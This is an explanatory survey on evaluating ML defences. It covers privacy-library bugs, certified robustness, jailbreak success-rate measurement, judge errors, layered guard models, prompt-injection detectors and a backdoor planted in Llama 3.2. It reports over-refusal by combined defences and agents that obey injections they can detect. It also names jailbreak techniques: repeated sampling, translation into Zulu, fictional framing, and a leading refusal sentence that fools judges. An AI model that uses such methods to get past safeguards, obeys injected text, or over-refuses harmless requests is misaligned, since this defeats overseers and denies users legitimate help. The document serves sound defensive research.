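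### Bugs in privacy software

A correct privacy proof guarantees nothing about a program that differs from the algorithm in the proof. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of 12 open-source libraries in February 2026 found 13 privacy violations.

Their main method examines the program's internal steps and does not need thousands of runs. It runs the program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, with the same random numbers, and replaces the output of each noisy step with the recorded one. Everything outside the noisy steps should be identical in both runs, so any difference means that private data has leaked into another part of the program. The method also checks whether one record changes the input to a noisy step by more than the program allows for.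 That maximum change, called the sensitivity, determines how much noise the step has to add. A second method runs suspicious noisy steps many times to estimate their privacy directly.

Many of the errors were simple:

- SmartNoise SDK limited extreme values in a copy of the data, then calculated its result from the original. One extreme record could therefore change the result by far more than the noise was meant to hide.
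- Synthcity had a formula that set the noise to zero for certain settings, which released the true value.
- MOSTLY AI ran two private calculations on the same column but counted the privacy cost of only one, so the actual ε_DP could be twice the reported one.
- Diffprivlib worked out the possible labels from the private data, which could reveal whether a rare label occurred at all.
- Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, used the exact size of the dataset as if it were public. This matters mainly for small datasets.

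Some errors reduce accuracy without causing a privacy leak. SmartNoise SQL, for example, used a wrong formula that made its privacy accounting too cautious.

Cebere and colleagues stopped testing each implementation at the first bug, so their count of 13 is incomplete. They found no violations in several other implementations, including TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy. That result covers only the datasets and code paths they tested, and the tests could easily miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

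The proof can also describe a slightly different algorithm from the one in the code. The standard analysis of DP-SGD covers the sum of a batch's gradients plus noise, but many programs then divide this noisy sum by the actual batch size. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, show that the division can leak information. If a batch has 100 records, adding one more makes the noise about 1% smaller after the division. That change is too small to detect in a single number but obvious across hundreds of thousands of parameters. Dividing by the expected batch size causes a similar problem if the program calculates that expected size from the private size of the dataset.

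Wang and colleagues audited four published DP-SGD implementations and found that all four leaked more than the standard analysis allows, which shows that the analysis does not apply to this code. The results do not measure the risk from a finished model, because the audits tested single training steps on small datasets and assumed an attacker who sees the whole update.

### Why a low result is not reassuring

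If a valid lower bound exceeds the claimed ε_DP, the claim is almost certainly false, whether the fault lies in the proof or the code. If the bound is lower, the claim may be true, or the audit may have used a weak attack, unsuitable canaries or too few runs. An audit cannot confirm that a claimed ε_DP is correct, because it tests only some datasets and canaries, while the definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets.

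Modi and colleagues showed that an audit's lower bound on ε can be far below the proven ε_DP. They added a filter to DP-SGD that regularly removes the training examples that are most unusual for the current model, such as those with the largest gradients. They proved that the filter leaves the guaranteed ε_DP unchanged. But in audits that insert unusual images and examine only the finished model, the filter reduced the lower bound to almost zero, with little loss of accuracy.

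One explanation is that the filter protects people with unusual records by excluding those records. Another is that it mainly removes canaries, which auditors deliberately make unusual, and so weakens the audit more than it would weaken a real attack. Modi and colleagues tried canaries designed to get past the filter, but the audit's bounds were still lower than without it. They accept that either the true ε_DP is much smaller than the proven one or auditors need better tests. Until somebody settles the question, only the unchanged proof counts as a guarantee.

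### What a large proven ε_DP means

Developers often choose a large ε_DP because a small one reduces accuracy too much. For CIFAR-10, Modi and colleagues cite results of about 60% accuracy at an ε_DP of 1 and a little over 80% at 8, compared with more than 99% without differential privacy.

At an ε_DP of 8, the proof does not rule out an attacker who is right about almost everyone, but such an attacker may not exist. *DIME* (2026) tested five membership attacks on image generators trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. With DP-SGD, all five did little better than guessing, whether the proven ε_DP was 1, 4 or 10. In *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026), a simple attack on a classifier of the Texas hospital data had an AUC of 55% at an ε_DP of 8, where guessing gives 50%. The classifier was only 42% accurate. Both results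 are averages, so a few people could still be badly exposed.

The audits suggest that better proofs would not bring the large values of ε_DP down much, at least for strong attackers. The lower bound of 6.7 found by Agrawal and colleagues means that no correct proof for that attacker could establish an ε_DP much below 6.7, which still allows a TPR about 800 times the FPR. The lower bound of 8.06, where the proven value was 10, came from an auditor who saw only the finished model, although the training started from weights chosen to make leakage as easy as possible to detect.

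A proof with a smaller ε_DP may still be possible for a weaker attacker, such as one who can only query a finished model whose training started from ordinary weights. Without such a proof, a developer who uses an ε_DP of 8 is relying mostly on the failure of known attacks, and has to test the training as thoroughly as a defence with no proof.

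## What do mathematical guarantees of robustness add?

To certify a classifier's prediction for an image x, a program computes a certified radius R(x) and proves that no change smaller than R(x) alters the predicted label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a large enough radius:

CA(ε) = (number of images xᵢ with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and R(xᵢ) ≥ ε) ÷ n

For an image the classifier gets right, the certified radius is never larger than the true minimum perturbation, and the change found by an attack is never smaller:

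R(x) ≤ d*(x) ≤ smallest successful change found by attacks

Suppose an image has a certified radius of 0.3 and the best attack on it requires a change of 0.8. The image is robust at a budget of 0.2 and not robust at 1.0, but whether it is robust at 0.5 is unknown. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Randomised smoothing

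Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works with any classifier, including very large networks:

1. The program makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label.
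3. The program estimates p, a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. If p is not above 50%, it abstains.
4. Otherwise, the certified radius in the l2 norm is

   R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.33 when p is 0.99. If σ is 0.5 and p is at least 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

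The proof considers the worst classifier that would give the same p. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by a distance ‖δ‖. This does most harm if all the wrong answers lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. Even then, the original label keeps a probability of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ÷ σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. In the example, the probability falls from 99% to 91% after a change of 0.5 and to 63% after a change of 1.0. It reaches 50% at 1.16, and up to that point the label still has a majority.

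This formula treats all other labels as one label. If the program also computes an upper bound q on the probability of the second most likely label, the radius is (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.45 instead of 0.26. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can follow from these probabilities alone.

### Sampling and cost

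Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program must estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the label and 100,000 new ones to estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. Using the same copies for both would bias the estimate upwards, as happens when privacy auditors report the largest of several bounds. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the label, p is at least 99% with 99.9% confidence.

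The remaining 0.1% is the failure probability, the highest chance that the program issues a false certificate for an image. On a test set of 10,000 images, the program could issue up to ten false certificates on average.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, they only establish that p is at least 99.993%, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Certified accuracy is zero beyond that radius, although the classifier may still be robust there. Raising σ extends the limit but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a classifier with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. One with σ = 1 had 12% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, but its clean accuracy was only 44%.

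In 2019, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set would have taken about 42 hours. Newer methods need less computing power. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer.

Predicting without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, because the vote is then nearly tied. The certificate does not rule out these abstentions, so it offers little protection against an attacker who benefits from them.

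### Certificates from the network's structure

Other certificates come from the network's own calculations and involve no sampling. One kind uses the Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far the network's scores can move for a given change to the input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certified l2 radius as

R = (highest score − second-highest score) ÷ (L × √2)

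If the two scores are 3 and 2 and L is 1, the radius is 0.71. The classifier only has to process the image once.

Keeping L small is difficult. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper bound on L, but if ten layers each have a constant of 2, the bound is 1,024 and the radius in the example shrinks to 0.0007. Developers therefore build networks whose layers all have a constant of at most 1. Standard attention layers, which most language models use, have no finite constant, so this method cannot certify them without changes to their design.

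A second kind of certificate comes from tracking the range of possible values through the network. If a pixel value can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a program calculates a range for every later value. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, often gives ranges that are too wide. Suppose two neurons both copy this pixel and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up until the program cannot rule out a wrong label, even if no attack could produce that label.

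A certified accuracy of zero can mean that the classifier is vulnerable or that the proof method is too weak. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that verification programs fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Networks trained to be easy to certify have lower clean accuracy and do worse against actual attacks. De Palma tries to narrow this gap by training a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the adversarially trained network's output scores instead of its internal values, which raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points in the paper's comparison.

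### How large is the gap?

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best certified results for the l2 norm, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The table shows recent results for both methods alongside those of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier under AutoAttack in Bunzel's list. The smoothing results come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), and the Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026).

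| Dataset and l2 budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.42 | Lipschitz | 92.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | MeanSparse | 95.5% | – | 87.3% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | Smoothing | 79% | 74% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% | – |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Lipschitz | 41.0% | 22.4% | – |

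At the same budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack is about 24 points above the certified figure. The 2019 method SmoothAdv already reached 63.4%, so smoothing has improved little here. The difference between 62.8% and 63.4% is well within sampling error for 500 test images. The ImageNet smoothing results come from 100 images and could be off by about nine points. RobustBench has no l2 leaderboard for ImageNet to compare them with.

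The 24-point gap compares two different classifiers, so it doesn't measure how loose the proof is. The smoothed classifier's robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 62.8% and its clean accuracy of 75.2%, so the proof understates it by at most about 12 points. MeanSparse has no certificate, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below its AutoAttack score of 87.3%. But that score would have to be more than 12 points too high for the smoothed classifier to be more robust. An adapted attack lowered the score of MeanSparse's l∞ version by only about two points, so MeanSparse is probably more robust, though nobody can prove it.

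Certified accuracy was higher on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet is the harder dataset, partly because Hedayatnia and colleagues used much larger pretrained models on ImageNet. They used a relatively small network on CIFAR-10 so that they could compare smoothing methods fairly.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is larger for the l∞ norm if the tester relies on an l2 certificate. The certificate needs an l2 radius of at least 1.74 to cover the usual l∞ budget on CIFAR-10. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of images at a radius of 1.0, and the share at 1.74 cannot be higher. The best known accuracy under attack is 73.71%.

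### A certificate against poisoning

A certificate can also bound the effect of changes to the training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts and trains a separate network on each. A fixed rule assigns each record to a part using only the record's contents, such as the sum of its pixel values. The networks then vote on each test image.

Adding or removing one record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. A changed vote takes one from the winner and can give one to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. The number of insertions and deletions that the certificate covers is

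ρ = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 networks vote 70 to 30. Changing 20 votes produces a tie at 50 each. If ties go against the winner, the certificate covers 19 records and an attacker needs at least 20. If ties go to the winner, it covers 20.

Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the altered record may move to a different part. A certificate for 19 insertions or deletions therefore covers only nine altered records. The proof also requires that training on the same records always produces the same network, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seeds.

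On CIFAR-10, the defence certified at least half of the test images against nine insertions or deletions of training images. That is 0.018% of the training set, whereas tests of backdoor defences often poison 1%. On the simpler MNIST digits, it certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. Splitting the training set into more parts leaves each network with less data to learn from, and with 100 parts each network would see only 500 CIFAR-10 images.

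A better method may not raise these numbers much. If the limit proposed in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its networks learn from as little data as possible. That constant could still matter a great deal in practice.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the certificate also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect without poisoned training data. The certificate guarantees that the triggered image gets the same label as it would from networks trained on clean data, so the attack still succeeds if the trigger fools those networks too.

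### Errors that a certificate allows

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, measured in its norm. The smoothing example, with a radius of 1.16, covers a change of 5/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image but not a change of 6/255. It also doesn't cover a sticker of five by five pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5, because the l2 size of that change is 4.3. Even for changes measured in the certified norm, a large radius can be harmful. The certified digit classifier kept its original answers after a person had redrawn the digits.

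The program can also differ from the proof. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, a problem that *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses. Suppose a network has 100 layers that should each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but rounding raises each constant to 1.001. The constant for the whole network could then reach 1.105, and the program would overstate the radius by about 10%. Hu and colleagues use an approximation in training that causes small errors of this kind, so they correct the layers after every pass through the data.

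Testers should attack certified classifiers too, as auditors do with differentially private training. If an attack changes a prediction within the radius of a Lipschitz certificate, the proof or the program contains an error. A certificate from randomised smoothing has some probability of being wrong, so a few such cases are possible, but many would point to an error.

Finally, a certified prediction can be wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees only that the answer stays wrong after small changes. Certified accuracy can exclude such predictions only because the test images have labels. Someone using the classifier on new photographs has no labels to check against, and could see a valid certificate beside a wrong answer.

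## When is a comparison between two defences fair?

Suppose one developer reports that attacks on its defence succeed 10% of the time, and another reports 30% for a rival defence. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for concluding that the first defence is safer. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. Similarly, a medical trial can't show that a new drug is better by comparing its patients' two-year survival with the three-year survival of patients on the old drug, however many patients take part.

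### What the rates count

An attack success rate for a language model is usually the share of goals achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and the tester decides how many attempts each goal gets. In an example Chouldechova and colleagues take from an earlier paper on Llama 2 13B, GCG, the gradient attack on text, succeeded on 31% of goals. Generation Exploitation, which only varies the settings by which the model picks its words, succeeded on 89%. But GCG got one response per goal, while Generation Exploitation got 392, from which a scoring model chose the most promising. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 succeeds 98% of the time, so the gap is little evidence that GCG is the weaker attack. A defence will likewise look safer if its developer allows one response per goal and a rival's developer allows 392.

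Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times, unaltered, with the model's word choice set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks reported 88% for the best one on this model, also with about 50 attempts per goal. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a jailbreak that does little better than repeating the request is a weak test of a defence.

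Two papers can use the same name for metrics they calculate differently. If three jailbreak templates each succeed on a different three of ten goals, the best template has a success rate of 30%, but for 90% of the goals, at least one template works. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the first figure and others for the second.

The requests also have to be harmful. The study of 17 jailbreaks concluded that two OpenAI models were especially vulnerable to requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. They found one that the policy clearly prohibited, seven that were borderline and two that were clearly harmless. A defence that refused all ten would have got a perfect score partly by refusing harmless requests.

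### Repeated attempts

Repeating a jailbreak attempt raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, as it does in extraction tests. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. That calculation assumes that all the attacker's goals are equally easy. If one goal in ten has a 20% chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average is still 2%, but repeated attempts succeed on only about 10% of goals.

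| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 2% chance | One goal in ten has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per goal cannot distinguish these two defences. The tester has to make many attempts at each goal and record the successes for each goal separately.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use such records to predict what would happen with more attempts. They assume that the chances for different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, the success rate after N attempts then follows from the rate after n:

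rate after N = 1 − (1 − rate after n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The tester estimates α from the recorded successes. α is small when many goals have a close-to-zero chance of success per attempt. Suppose attacks on two defences both succeed on 40% of goals after 100 attempts. If α is 0.3 for one defence and 0.1 for the other, the formula predicts success rates of 70% and 52% respectively after 1,000 attempts.

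Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points. A simpler method's average error was 12 points. Their method treats attempts as independent, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures. It also assumes that attackers eventually achieve every goal, which would be badly wrong for the last column of the table.

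Rankings can change with the number of attempts, much as rankings of image classifiers change with ε. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate after one attempt had the higher rate after 15. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal on the small model Vicuna-7B, between a jailbreak that keeps rephrasing the request and one that hides it in a science-fiction story. The rephrasing attack led by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 responses per goal and the story attack could produce one. With at most five responses each, the rephrasing attack trailed by 50 points. For that second comparison, the researchers also cut the rephrasing attack's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

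### Errors by the judge

Two rates may count the same thing and still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let α now stand for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, but 90% and 30% on the second. A tester who knows these rates can undo the error:

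α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the first system, this gives (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), or 50%. The tester needs a sample of human labels for each defence to estimate the rates, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge that works well on one model's answers may do worse on another's.

Automated judges differ greatly in how well they detect successful jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several with human majority votes on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task detected 97% of the successes, but it also had false alarms and counted about 17% more successes than people did. Three general chat models detected between 6% and 65%. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer changed the chat models' verdicts at least 57% of the time, and a single refusal sentence at the start was often enough to change them. A defence that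 only taught a model to refuse in its first sentence and then comply could therefore seem to work if a chat model were the judge.

In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic had a success rate of 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a language-model judge. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English. The language-model judge and a trained classifier also ranked two attacks in opposite orders. Under the classifier, the translation attack succeeded 62.7% of the time and the science-fiction attack never did, while under the language-model judge the rates were 2.7% and 37.3%.

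The more times an attack is tried, the more likely a judge is to record a false success. If a judge mistakes 1% of harmless responses for successful attacks, it has a 63% chance of recording at least one success among 100 harmless responses. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any jailbreak. Keyword matching recorded at least one success for every request, and the language-model judge did so for half of them. The judge's count may also include some false successes, but it is still a good reason not to treat one refusal as proof that a model will keep refusing.

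A judge may also refuse to score a response. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a study of defences around two older language models, the judge refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. A second judge scored 167 of these as successful attacks. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have made most of the defences look 7 to 9 percentage points better than they were.

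### Sampling error

If a defence stops all 100 attacks in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate of the attacks is below about 3%. If the rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 independent trials would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the same confidence level, n trials without a success give an upper limit of roughly 3 ÷ n. This limit allows for luck in the trials but not for a better attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed had no successes in 300 attempts against one combination of defences, and reported this as finding no successful attack within their search budget, "not as a measured zero".

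When two defences are tested on the same requests, the tester should look at the requests that got past only one of them. Suppose 10 of 100 requests get past defence A and 18 get past defence B. If all 10 are among the 18, eight requests get past only B and none get past only A. If the defences were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur only 0.8% of the time. If instead only two requests get past both defences, eight get past only A and 16 get past only B. Equally good defences would produce a split at least that uneven 15% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that A is better.

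Alotaibi and Ahmed used this test on a defence that sends the model four slightly garbled copies of each prompt and answers with the majority. Attacks succeeded 74% of the time without the defence and 65% with it. Of 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without the defence and 15 only with it. A split this uneven would have a probability of 0.03% if the defence did nothing. The 300 attempts were three runs on the same 100 requests, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that probability suggests.

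### What a defence costs

A defence may lower attack success by making the model worse or by using more computing. The defence that votes over four copies, for example, takes roughly four times as much computing per answer. A comparison is easiest to interpret when these drawbacks are equal, as when researchers tuned DP-SGD to match the accuracy of rival privacy defences. If one defence stops more attacks and the other refuses fewer honest users, the better choice depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

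When attacks are rare, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones, as they can for detectors of backdoored models. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless inputs. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs would then raise 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set where half the inputs were attacks, 99% of its alarms would be correct.

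Real detectors often do worse. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injections in web pages. The best general model, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless pages in HTML form. The researchers' own small detector flagged only 1.35%, but it had the advantage of being trained on pages from the same collection. If one page in 10,000 contained an attack, over 99% of the small detector's alarms would still be false. That might be tolerable if an alarm only started a second, slower check, but not if it blocked the page.

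Every attacked page in this test has a clean copy that is identical except for the injection, so a detector cannot succeed by recognising the page's topic or style, as the blind methods did in flawed membership tests. Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when they were looking for one but obeyed it while working on a task, so measuring a detection rate does not replace testing the agent.

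A tester who compares how many attacks two detectors catch should set both to the same false alarm rate, measured on inputs like those the detectors will face. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector's threshold to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but at that threshold it blocked 26% of a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

### Defences in layers

Developers often combine defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two layers let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

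p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With p₁ = 20%, p₂ = 10% and independent failures (ρ = 0), 2% of attacks get through. If ρ is 0.5, the share is 8%.

This formula applies only when both layers face the same prompts, but a real attacker writes prompts for the system they are attacking. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measure whether separate attacks on two layers achieve the same goals, whether a single prompt gets past both layers, and how often an attack on the assembled system succeeds. These measurements are not interchangeable, and the system's operator mainly needs the third.

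The researchers put seven layers of defence around Vicuna-7B, including filters for odd-looking text, detectors that read the model's internal values, and a separate language model (a guard model) that screens prompts and answers. The attacks searched for combinations of sentences that would make the model comply with 100 harmful requests. In the table, the prediction is the share of attempts in which every layer failed when the researchers attacked it alone.

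| System | Best single layer | Prediction | Whole system attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Two detectors of internal values | 73% | 67% | 75% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection, so the other six layers added little that the test could detect. Without the guard model, the six layers together were better than any one of them, but the improvement was less than half of what the results from testing each layer separately had suggested. None of the four pairs that the researchers attacked did better than its stronger member.

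Combining layers also increased false refusals. The undefended model refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the layers were tested separately, at least one layer refused 60 of the requests, but the combined system refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. One layer changes the model's instructions and another garbles the prompt, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the combined system refused all but two.

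Measures of overlap between defence layers need an undefended model as a control. Given the same 800 attack prompts, two of the layers failed on exactly the same ones because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the undefended model's answers. Without the control, this overlap could be mistaken for a shared weakness. When the researchers attacked layers separately, failures were also correlated, but no more clearly than in two runs of the same attack with no defence. Much of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others.

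How well the guard model worked depended on the attack. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, the success rate against the guard rose from 3% to 19%, even though the new attack tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The guard barely reduced this attack's success rate, which was 22% with no defence. These results cover only single-turn jailbreaks on two small models released in 2023, so they are weak evidence about how well current guard models work. They are still a good reason to test an assembled system directly, with more than one kind of attack.

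### Effects on other threats

A defence that protects against one threat can make another worse. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with an adversarially trained one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 8/255 | Membership attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
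| Adversarial | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |

Adversarial training makes a classifier's answers stable around its training images, but much of that stability does not carry over to new images. Under attack, the adversarially trained classifier was right on 96% of its training images and 47% of the test images, and an attacker can use this difference to recognise members of the training set. Membership accuracy also rose with the perturbation budget used in training, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 72.4% at 4/255. Both classifiers fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the effect may be smaller with methods that overfit less. In the same study, some certifiable networks that fitted their training data poorly showed no extra leakage.

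Privacy defences can reduce robustness. In a model inversion attack, the attacker uses a face-recognition network to reconstruct a recognisable face of someone in its training data. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied three defences that seem to work by making the network rely on patterns people cannot see. These patterns don't help the attacker reconstruct a face, but they are easy to disturb. For each percentage point by which the defences lowered the reconstruction rate, robust accuracy fell by 0.31 to 5.4 points, depending on the size of the perturbation. To test the explanation, Torp and colleagues trained a network to use such patterns, and the reconstruction rate fell from 84% to 6.5%.

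Several other defences seemed to avoid this trade-off between privacy and robustness. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked them again with a different loss and larger steps. For one defence, NegLS, the reconstruction rate rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, so it had seemed private mostly because the earlier attack was weak. With better attacks and a different judge of the reconstructions, robustness predicted leakage much more closely, though still imperfectly.

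The results also depended on which separate classifier was used to decide whether a reconstructed face was recognisable. For one adversarially trained network, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructions, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of the same images. Smith and colleagues do not treat either figure as correct. The second classifier may be biased towards images from a network trained in the same way, and human judges would be a better check.

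Some side effects are helpful, within limits. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for testing defences against threats they were not designed for. They planted a backdoor in Llama 3.2 3B while training it to classify the sentiment of short texts, and tested whether DP-SGD would stop the backdoor.

| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | Attack success, no defence | DP-SGD, ε_DP = 8 | DP-SGD, ε_DP = 1 |
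|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD can suppress the effect of a few poisoned records, but not of thousands that change the model in the same direction. It would have looked like an excellent defence against backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned records, and useless in a test with only 3,367. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points at an ε_DP of 8 and 7.6 points at an ε_DP of 1.
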